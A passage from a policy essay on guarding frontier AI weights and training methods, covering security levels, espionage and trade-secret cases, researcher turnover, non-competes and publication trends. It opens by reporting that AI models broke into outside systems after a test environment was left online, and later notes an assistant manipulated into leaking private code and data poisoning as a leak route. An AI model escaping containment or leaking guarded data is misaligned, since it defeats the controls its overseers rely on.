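Models have also got into real networks by accident. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left one of Anthropic's test environments connected to the internet, and some of the company's most powerful models then broke into outside systems. Anthropic discovered the break-ins when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Both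 developers were testing their models' ability to break into systems and failed to contain it, which is a reason to doubt how reliably they would maintain the much stricter isolation of level 5.

### What protected weights would leave open

Protecting weights would mostly prevent a sudden loss of the American lead. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders without any publicly confirmed theft of a leading American company's weights. If they have stolen none, perfect protection would leave the lead about the same size, but it would prevent a single theft from erasing it. Protection becomes more valuable as the lead grows, because a thief would gain more from stealing the weights.

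Outsiders can also use a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced a limited test release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group kept using it regularly, though reportedly not for hacking. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of a commercial model, and can build on the open models that Chinese companies publish.

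Securing the weights also would not protect what people know. A company's researchers might explain a new training method to each other in a few sentences, in the kind of meeting transcripts and internal messages that Cathedral says its agents reached.

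## Leaked methods: why ideas are harder to guard than files

A company can lock its weights on a few servers because hardly anyone needs to read them, but it can't confine a training method that way. The engineers who use the method write it into source code, discuss it in chat messages, sketch it on whiteboards and remember it when they go home. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the fullest attempt so far to work out how companies could protect methods. They adapted the five security levels that RAND had drawn up for weights. They concluded that companies can do a lot to prevent leaks, but that keeping methods from a capable state would disrupt researchers' daily work more than keeping weights from it would.

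### What makes a method hard to keep

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described six properties of an insight. Size, access, location and visibility affect how easily it leaks. Its range of uses and how long it stays valuable affect how much a thief would want it.

| Property | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A training system of tens of thousands of lines of code | A trick that takes one sentence to explain |
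| Access | A small research team | Engineers and IT staff across the company |
| Location | One guarded store of code | Code, slides, chat logs and people's memories |
| Visibility | A training trick that leaves no trace in the model's behaviour | The idea of a reasoning model, which any user can see at work |
| Range of uses | One niche task | Almost any model |
| Time it stays valuable | Weeks | Years |

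Someone who hears a one-sentence trick only has to remember it, while someone who steals a large training system has to copy files, which monitoring software may notice, and then get the code to run on different machines. A short list of failed experiments could also save a rival a lot of money, because AI companies use most of their research compute on things other than final training runs.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easily a company can defend it, though they based this judgement on discussion with experts, not on a measured correlation. The transformer's attention mechanism, for example, is a very valuable idea that is also very short. If they are right, a company can't protect its most valuable methods by guarding only a few big systems.

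A method also tends to exist in several forms at once. A training recipe may be in code, in a design document and in its inventors' memories, and a thief needs only one of these. Encrypting the code, for example, does not stop an engineer from explaining the recipe to an outsider. For this reason the researchers did not try to match particular defences to particular types of insight.

Some forms are more useful to a thief than others, though. A rival who hears only the explanation still has to write the code and get it working by trial and error. The academics who rebuilt AlphaFold 2 from its broad outline needed up to seven months, and their system was slightly weaker. So if the idea leaks but the details stay secret, a company may keep some of its lead.

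### Forty-four ways out

The evidence for the RAND framework comes mainly from 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely in their own time. The experts judged whether each route of attack was feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and whether a company could defend against it. The researchers turned the yes-or-no answers into scores out of five, then compared the attack and defence scores to find where their draft security levels were too weak or too strict. They also interviewed eight experts at length.

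Most of the 20 were security specialists, and only one was an expert in AI research. Their ratings are therefore informed opinion about how secrets get out, but weak evidence of how much security would slow research.

The final list has 44 routes, of which 38 come from the earlier study of weights. The six new ones are:

- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding a camera or microphone inside it
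- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- drawing an employee out in conversation
- learning from former employees
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later gives secrets away

Most of these would be little use for stealing weights, since nobody can photograph two terabytes of data. They work for methods because a diagram or a few lines of code may be enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cited experiments at 46 companies in 2016. In 91% of attempts, testers obtained sensitive information just by looking, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. A leading AI company may be more careful than those 46, and much of what a visitor can see on a screen is less valuable than a training method.

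The experts worried more about people than about computers. Spies can bribe, blackmail or seduce employees, or train a recruit who then applies for a job. The experts also worried about staff who say too much at a conference or a party. A spy can draw someone out by starting an ordinary technical conversation and steering it. AI researchers are easy targets because their field values open discussion, and they may not realise which details their employer considers secret.

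The experts thought that even an amateur with $1,000 could use several of the routes, such as passwords left in the open, badly configured systems and compromised open-source software. These routes work mostly because the company is careless, so ordinary good practice removes much of the risk.

### Two court cases

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft of AI know-how, which Aschenbrenner cited in 2024. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the hardware that connects them and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. During this period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company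 and began founding another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He saved the files on his own computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The judge let the theft convictions stand but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

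Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported that Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day and ordered him to pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

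The case supports Aschenbrenner less than it seemed to in 2024. Prosecutors proved a theft but not a Chinese state operation, and the trade secrets concerned the infrastructure for training models more than methods for improving them. Still, Ding took thousands of pages, which should be the easiest kind of secret for a company to guard. About 19 months after his first upload, he was still a Google employee and could still download the files. The documents also made the theft easier to prove, because prosecutors could show them to a jury. If he had memorised a training trick and described it to a colleague in Beijing, there might have been no case. Court records therefore probably overstate how often secrets leak through stolen documents rather than conversations.

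In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Officials say he wanted to capture sensitive discussions of the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's announcement, gives more detail on the allegations. OpenAI staff found the device at the end of September, plugged into the back of a television in a room that executives used. They concluded that someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors say the engineer had no authority to enter the room, and that security staff later found a similar device in a bag with his wallet and identity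 card. The charge is intercepting conversations, not espionage, and the defence has asked the public to withhold judgement.

If the allegations are true, the engineer used one of the six routes that RAND had to add for methods. A recorder in an executives' meeting room could pick up results and plans from several research teams without access to the company's network. OpenAI found this recorder quickly, but a company can't tell whether it has missed others.

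### One question at five levels

To show how work changes as security tightens, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagined Dr Chen, a researcher who chooses training data at an AI company. Another team has invented a recipe that saves a lot of compute, and Chen needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

In a company with no internal barriers, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves a copy on her laptop. At level 1, the company has encrypted its messages and tightened its logins, but every employee can still open the recipe, so one stolen password could expose all the company's methods.

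At level 2 the company shares sensitive research only with people who need it. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team. The head sends a summary of how the recipe responds to different data, but not the recipe itself, because Chen doesn't need it. This arrangement adds little burden, but it depends on habit and on managers' judgement.

Level 3 makes the compartments formal. Each has a code name, a list of authorised people and its own nondisclosure agreement. A researcher inside the recipe's compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the company's software logs the transfer and flags it as the first of its kind. An employee who tried to collect material from many compartments would set off an alarm. Staff also have to stop using personal devices and USB sticks for research and clear their desks of sensitive papers.

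At level 4 the most sensitive work moves to networks with no outside connection. Two people must approve Chen's summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her as the source if it leaked. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controlled every server in Chen's would learn nothing about the recipe. The company may also circulate slightly altered versions of a method to see which one turns up elsewhere. Employees need permission for some foreign trips and must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. Staff in the most trusted jobs must take holidays so that their replacements have a chance to notice wrongdoing.

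At level 5, Chen does not know who works on the recipe and cannot ask them anything. Her request goes through an office whose staff handle the paperwork but may not see the technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it across on a storage device. Researchers on the most sensitive methods need a government-style clearance, work only in secure buildings and may have to live on site. A single country would normally issue the clearances, which shuts out even excellent foreign researchers.

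All this makes theft much harder. At level 1 a single password may be enough, while at level 5 a foreign service has to recruit someone or break in separately for every compartment it wants to steal from. A recruit can still hand over any secret they have access to in their own compartment. Compartments limit how many secrets one person can betray, but they do much less to protect a one-sentence trick that everyone inside the compartment has to know.

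The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, on the danger from insiders, and on the need for compartments. They disagreed about physical protection. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential against a state. If prosecutors are right about the recorder at OpenAI, the case supports the intelligence experts' view, since no firewall would have stopped it, although searching the room would have helped more than shielding it.

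Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought a company might reasonably aim for security level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it judged the weights to be the likelier target. Aschenbrenner would object that the methods should be protected first.

### What compartments cost in research speed

Aschenbrenner used a 10% slowdown as his example when he argued that American companies should accept tight security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not estimate the slowdown, but they expected security levels 4 and 5 to fundamentally change how a company operates, which sounds like a slowdown of more than 10%.

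Some arithmetic shows how little delay it takes to reach 10%. If a team has to stop work whenever it waits for an answer from another compartment, then

extra time = number of requests × delay per request

Suppose a 100-day project needs ten such answers. If each takes an extra day, the project takes 10% longer. Three extra days per answer would make it 30% longer, which cuts the team's speed by about 23%. A three-day delay seems plausible for level 5, where several people have to write, check and carry each reply. A team that can do other work while it waits would lose less. But the formula leaves out questions that researchers never ask because they don't know another team has the answer, which would add to the loss.

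If tight security slows the leader by 23%, it helps the leader only if theft had been supplying the follower with more than 23% of the leader's normal pace, rather than more than 10%. That is a much stronger assumption, especially since the follower also learns from papers, open models and its own experiments.

Classified research offers anecdotes about how compartments hamper work, but no good measurement of the effect. The physicist Richard Feynman told one of the best known in his talk *Los Alamos from Below*. During the war, young soldiers ran calculating machines for the atomic bomb project without knowing what the numbers were for, and they solved three problems in nine months. After the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, got permission for Feynman to tell them, they solved nine in three months. Feynman credited their new interest in the work, which led them to invent better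 procedures. The ninefold improvement is no guide to how much an AI company would lose by using compartments, because Feynman was recalling events from about 30 years earlier and few AI employees know as little about the purpose of their work as those soldiers did.

Oppenheimer also let the scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work with one another fairly freely, behind a fence that kept everyone else out. This helped them solve problems that cut across specialities, but it also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for the Soviet Union, learn enough about the bomb to pass on its design.

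Limiting what teams can share with each other may harm AI research more than it harms work that managers can divide into parts. An engineer can often build a component to a written specification without seeing the rest of the machine. An AI researcher's method has to work inside a model that other teams keep changing, and methods affect one another. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a set of improvements saved much less compute together than their separate savings implied. A team that tested its own improvement without knowing about the others would have overestimated its value. Chen's question is similar, because the value of the recipe depends on the data.

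Dividing people up also has a cost that grows along with the protection. Take 200 researchers who can all talk to one another, and split them into five equal compartments:

pairs who can talk before = 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900

pairs who can talk after = 5 × (40 × 39 / 2) = 3,900

A spy in one compartment can now reach about a fifth of the secrets, but only about a fifth of the pairs of researchers can still compare notes. Research wouldn't slow down fivefold, because most of the separated pairs would never have had anything useful to say to each other. A manager can also keep people who work together in the same compartment. But nobody knows in advance which conversation between strangers will produce the next important method.

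The alternative is the Los Alamos arrangement, with tight security around the whole group and few restrictions on sharing within it. Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred researchers at one secure site could work this way. The researchers could still exchange ideas, but a single spy could learn nearly everything, and on Dean's assumptions a group of that size very probably contains one.

AI systems that do research could ease this conflict. A company can confine a copy of a model to one compartment, record everything it writes and be sure that it won't discuss the work socially, as an employee might. The company would have to run the model inside each isolated network, since RAND's level 4 rules out coding assistants that send data to an outside supplier. A model with access to every compartment could also combine results that no single employee may see together. But Brass-Gershovich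 and colleagues warned that a coding assistant with wide access can reveal guarded methods to unauthorized people. They noted that in 2025 researchers got GitHub's assistant to leak code from private projects. A research model that had read every team's work would be far more useful than that assistant, and anyone who could question it might be able to extract the company's secrets.

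## Researchers who change employer

A company that divides its research among sealed teams can still lose a secret whenever someone resigns. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even an amateur could get secrets out of a former employee. A rival company can do this by offering people jobs, without needing a spy.

### What a researcher carries

Researchers who change employer take facts with them, such as how large a model is or which mixture of data went into it. The old employer can forbid them by contract to repeat these facts. They also take judgement, which they cannot leave behind. Someone who has trained large models has a sense of which ideas deserve an expensive test, and can often tell early that a training run is going wrong. A researcher who spent a year on a method that failed will steer a new employer away from it, perhaps without ever describing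 the experiments.

Much of what researchers know is tacit. In the best-known study of tacit knowledge, the British sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser in the early 1970s. The design was in print, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from published papers alone. The laboratories that succeeded had all dealt directly with people who already had a working laser, and some that had this contact still failed.

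MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, similarly concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense become "uninvented", and making them again would partly require reinventing them. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had expected that producing the plutonium or enriched uranium would be the hard part. MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the weapon would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

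A thief who has only a company's documents learns less than the people who wrote them know, but a rival that hires one of those people gets someone who can answer questions, spot mistakes and train others. Even so, a whole programme needs much more than one expert. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gave a deliberately incomplete list of what a country needs for a nuclear weapon, including processing plants, computing power, money, a test site and several kinds of specialist. The equivalent for AI would be chips, data and a team of engineers.

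Tacit knowledge probably matters less in AI than in laser building, because much of an AI researcher's craft ends up in code, and moving code to another machine is easier than rebuilding a laser. Competent rivals also have most of the craft already, so they may need only a hint. The academics who nearly matched AlphaFold 2 started from little more than a broad outline. If a hint is enough, a hired researcher would save rivals time but give them nothing they couldn't have got another way.

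### How many people move

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) compared how well AI companies hold on to their staff. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that the figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023 and give the share still there two years later. If people leave at a steady rate, then

yearly loss = 1 − √(share still there after two years)

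| Company | Still there after two years | Yearly loss | Leavers per year from a group of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 6 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 9 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 10 |

At these rates, confining a secret to a few dozen people protects it less well against resignations than against spies. On Dean's assumption that 1% of staff are spies, a group of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none. But even at Anthropic's rate, the chance that none of them resigns within a year is below 0.5%. The people who know the most valuable secrets may well stay longer than average, since their employers pay them to. The lower rates are fairly ordinary. SignalFire (2026) put yearly turnover among engineers at the largest American technology companies at about 9%.

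Many researchers who leave an AI company go straight to a competitor. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Thirteen of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper have left. DeepMind hired 12 people for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic hired 22 for each one it lost in 2025. Some of its recruits came from universities, but a company that gains staff this quickly probably benefits more from free movement than it loses, and has little reason to ask for limits on it.

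In 2025 Meta tried to reach the frontier of AI by offering researchers very high pay. It hired four from OpenAI in a single week in June (Gurman and Wagner 2025, *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*) and offered some people as much as $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Two recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI after less than a month (The Decoder 2025, *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks*). They could take impressions of Meta's plans with them, so a company that hires aggressively also exposes its own secrets.

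Researchers also leave to start companies. Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three well-known colleagues to found Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. That much money buys a good deal of compute, which lets the founders use what they know. Start-ups lose people too. Thinking Machines, started by OpenAI's former technology chief, lost four co-founders within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). The fourth, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI.

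Tighter secrecy may drive researchers away. DeepMind's losses coincided with stricter publication rules, including a six-month embargo on some papers. Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. Staff also mentioned low morale, rivals' cash offers and the chance to own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public, so the rules were at most one cause among several. If the rules did contribute, DeepMind delayed its papers but lost some of the researchers who wrote them to competitors.

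Far fewer researchers move between American and Chinese employers. Epoch AI noted that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at such institutions in 2025. Fortune (2026), reporting on the departures from Thinking Machines, observed that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had built competitive models without competing for the same people. That is evidence against hiring as the explanation for China's progress. A few senior moves could still matter a lot. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind for the Chinese company ByteDance in early 2025, and Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December.

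### What contracts and courts can stop

A non-compete clause is a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where most of the leading American companies have their headquarters, doesn't enforce them. Employers there have to rely on confidentiality agreements and on trade-secret law, which forbids taking or using valuable information that a company has made reasonable efforts to protect.

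xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tested how far that law reaches. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted taking secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI as well. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the second suit in February 2026 because, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported, xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

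xAI tried again with more detail about Li's recruitment. He had given OpenAI a presentation, and xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted his knowledge of reinforcement learning because it was behind in that area. Lin dismissed the suit for good in June. She held that employers routinely ask candidates about past projects, and that a ruling for xAI could make them liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). OpenAI maintained that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. The case against Li himself was still active when The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) appeared, and he denies wrongdoing.

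Even a stronger complaint would have been hard to prove. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden asked how xAI could ever have shown that OpenAI used a stolen method. A method that improves training may leave no trace in the finished model, so the accuser would need to see the rival's code and records. If the new employer used the knowledge only to avoid repeating a failed experiment, the code would not show it either.

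Apple brought a larger case against OpenAI in July 2026. It accuses OpenAI's chief hardware officer, a former Apple vice-president, of using Apple's codenames in recruitment and telling candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews, according to Fortune (2026). More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of people from a competitor is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if they had taken confidential documents and the company was using them.

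The courts thus draw roughly the same line as the one between facts and judgement. An employee who copies files before leaving, as Linwei Ding did at Google, risks prison, while one who takes only memories faces little legal risk in practice, even if some of those memories are trade secrets. The law therefore protects a system of tens of thousands of lines of code fairly well, but gives almost no protection to a trick that can be explained in one sentence.

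British employers have been able to delay employees' moves to competitors. Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* explains that courts there enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate interest and is reasonable in scope, length and area. The government suspects that many employees also obey clauses that no court would uphold. Companies can also set long notice periods and put departing employees on garden leave, during which they stay at home on full pay. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year on full pay.

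In a field that moves this fast, a few months' wait takes much of the value out of what a leaver knows. Suppose that better methods account for the whole of a follower's lag, and that methods improve threefold a year. A leaver's knowledge is then worth

3^((lag − wait) / 12)

times the follower's compute, with both times in months. If the follower is six months behind, a researcher who arrives at once brings methods worth a factor of 1.7. After three months at home the factor is 1.3, and after six months the follower has caught up with everything the researcher knew on leaving. Judgement lasts longer than this, and so does an exceptional secret that the follower would not have found in the meantime. But for ordinary methods, a year's leave is longer than most estimates of China's lag, let alone the gaps between American companies.

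British policy is moving the other way. On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a law to restrict non-competes, which he said some companies had taken "too far" (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). A month earlier Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, had published a letter from 20 founders calling for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave (Syzov, 2026, on the Ukrainian site InternetUA). British founders think California's rule gives start-ups there an advantage in hiring.

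The promise may change little for AI researchers. In February the competition regulator (CMA 2026) had endorsed banning non-competes only below a salary threshold and limiting their length above it, where DeepMind's researchers would presumably fall. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to use more garden leave instead, though the government has said it will also look at long notice periods. The autumn Budget gave employers little clarity about the plan, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

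### What a clearance would add

If the government classified a company's methods, everyone who worked with those methods would need a security clearance. In the United States, people with access to classified information sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement. They must submit relevant writing for review before publishing it and report foreign travel in advance. Anyone who passes on the secrets risks prosecution, even if they took no documents.

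Secrecy would do little to stop researchers from moving between American companies. Cleared engineers often change jobs among defence contractors, and government agencies generally accept one another's clearances. A researcher who moved from one cleared AI company to another would still have to keep the old employer's compartmented information secret, but would bring the same judgement to the new job. A company that wanted to keep its methods from a cleared competitor would still depend mostly on trade-secret law.

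A clearance does more against foreign rivals, but it generally doesn't stop a former holder from taking a job abroad. It makes disclosing the secrets there a crime, though a researcher who had settled permanently in China would have less reason to fear prosecution than one who planned to return home. RAND's strictest level of protection for methods adds travel restrictions and on-site housing, which make contact with a foreign employer easier to notice but last only as long as the job.

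Secrecy would most affect who could do the work. The United States gives clearances only to citizens, with rare and limited exceptions. MacroPolo, a think tank, identified leading AI researchers by their papers at a major conference and sorted them by where they took their first degree. Among those working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had taken it in China and 37% in the United States. The sample includes researchers at universities as well as companies, and a first degree does not establish citizenship. Many of the 63% with foreign first degrees have since become Americans, so a clearance rule would exclude a smaller share.

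Suppose it excluded 40% of a company's researchers. If research speed is proportional to the number of researchers, the company slows by 40%. If speed grows only with the square root of that number, because people get in one another's way or wait for the same chips, then

loss of speed = 1 − √0.6 ≈ 23%

Both figures are well above the 10% slowdown that Aschenbrenner was willing to accept. Nobody knows which is more accurate, because the only attempt to measure how far researchers can replace experiments was inconclusive. A company could reduce the loss by requiring clearances only for its most valuable methods. But researchers without clearance could not work on the most interesting problems, and some would leave.

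Where researchers went would matter as much as how many moved. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The American authorities kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. After the delay, he still had his judgement about how to organise such a programme.

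Most leading Chinese researchers in America stay there, so a rule that shut them out of the best work could cause the departures it was meant to prevent. Another argument for exclusion is that a foreign intelligence service can get secrets from a researcher who never changes jobs by putting pressure on relatives at home. The strength of this argument depends on how often that happens, and there is hardly any public evidence about it.

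China has gone further than the United States in restricting its own people. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely, and that the company's parent held their passports. Shortly before, The Wall Street Journal had reported that the Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting America, fearing that they might reveal secrets or be detained by the United States. Holding employees' passports can stop them from leaving for a foreign rival or carelessly revealing secrets at a foreign conference, but it also makes the company less attractive to Chinese researchers in America who are thinking of going home. The restrictions also protect less than they would at an American company, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and many of its methods.

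### Domestic rivals and foreign ones

| Measure | Effect on moves to a domestic rival | Effect on moves to a foreign rival |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret suits | Deter people from copying files, but not from using their judgement | The same, with weaker enforcement once the person is abroad |
| Non-competes and paid leave | Delay of up to a year in Britain; no non-competes in California | A similar delay, if the person respects it |
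| Clearances and lifelong silence | Little effect between cleared companies | Strong deterrent for people who want to return, weaker for those who don't |
| Exclusion of foreign nationals | None on citizens | Fewer people with secrets to take, but more reason for excluded researchers to leave |
| Control of passports | None | Closes the route while it lasts |

Only the last measure comes close to stopping researchers from taking what they know abroad, and a democratic government would find it hard to impose on people who have committed no crime. The main way to stop them from taking it to another employer at home is to put all the sensitive work under one employer. Aschenbrenner's government project would do that, since there would be no second cleared company to join. As long as several companies compete, a method discovered at one will probably reach the others after a few researchers change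 jobs, and a foreign intelligence service can then look for it at whichever company has the weakest security.

Any new rule would also come too late for the people who have already left. Former employees of the leading companies now work across the industry, and most of them have signed nothing stricter than a commercial confidentiality agreement. Their knowledge of particular methods will lose most of its value within a year or two. A government that introduced clearances would therefore get the full benefit only after that time, and only for methods its companies discovered after it introduced them.

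## Published papers and open models

A paper or an open-weight model makes knowledge available to every developer at once, while a researcher who changes jobs takes it to one company at a time. A company can keep its future work secret, but it can't recall what is already public, such as the transformer paper or the weights of DeepSeek R1, which anyone may copy and reuse. Its secrecy also doesn't affect what other developers publish.

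### From open papers to embargoes

Google published the transformer in 2017 in enough detail for others to build one, and OpenAI used the design for GPT-1 a year later. OpenAI described the size and training of its first three GPT models. In 2020 it also published advice on balancing model size against data, and DeepMind published a correction in 2022.

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In March 2023 it left GPT-4's size, design, training data and compute out of its technical report on the model, citing both competition and safety. That month Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up the field. It does publish much of its safety research.

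Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI (summarised in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Investors had worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI, which built ChatGPT on a design Google had published.

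DeepMind's six-month embargo on papers gives it a modest advantage. At the usual rate of progress, a six-month lead in every method is equivalent to having about 1.7 times the compute. The embargo gives less than that because it covers only one company's papers and followers have other sources.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition averaged 41 points, which was 17 lower than a year earlier but four higher than in 2023. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored nothing for information about the model itself, such as its size and design. Anthropic rose from fifth in 2023 to second in 2025 among the six companies scored in every edition.

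Scores fell partly because the researchers added indicators and raised the standard for several old ones. The index is also a poor guide to what rivals can learn. Its indicators include data licences and a model's effects after release, which matter more to customers and regulators than to competitors. IBM came top with 95 points, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, even though both publish model weights. A rival would probably learn more about building a frontier model from DeepSeek than from IBM.

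### Where an open model's methods came from

Barnett compiled a list of 36 methods from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 that shows what strong open models have gained from open publication. He recorded each method's country of origin and whether it came from a company or a university. The table sorts the methods by origin and date, and Google's total includes DeepMind.

| Origin | Up to 2022 | 2023 and 2024 | Total |
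|---|---|---|---|
| Google and OpenAI | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Other American companies | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| American universities | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese companies | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Twenty of the 36 methods came wholly or partly from American companies, which could have kept them private. Some had good reasons to publish. Nvidia contributed three ways of spreading a large model across many chips, and it sells more chips when more developers can train large models. Meta contributed five methods during the years when it was promoting open models. A secrecy policy would have had to bind these companies as well as the few that now lead.

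A count of methods understates how much Google gave away. The transformer and DeepMind's correction were two of the 36 methods listed, but they accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. If Google had kept both secret, its rivals would have missed much of that gain unless they had found the ideas themselves.

The list also shows the leaders publishing fewer of their methods. Of the eight methods dated 2024, five came from DeepSeek, two from Meta, one from an American university, and none from Google or OpenAI. These figures exaggerate the change, since companies tend to cite their own work, but Meta and DeepSeek built strong models with little help from the leaders' recent papers.

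Barnett could list only published methods, so the list can't show how well Meta or DeepSeek would have done without them. It also leaves out everything after the first stage of training, including the methods that produce reasoning models.

### What Chinese developers publish

DeepSeek publishes technical details along with its models' weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on the model that CAISI tested in April, describes the model's design, training software and stages of training. The larger version has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it works with a million tokens of text, it needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor needed, and a tenth of the memory for text it has already processed. The report explains how DeepSeek made these reductions.

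It also passes on lessons about what goes wrong at scale. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to a running signal. Researchers at ByteDance had proposed carrying several signals side by side and mixing them between layers. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. Mixing can make a signal grow, and the growth compounds:

growth over 60 layers at 10% per layer = 1.1^60 ≈ 300-fold

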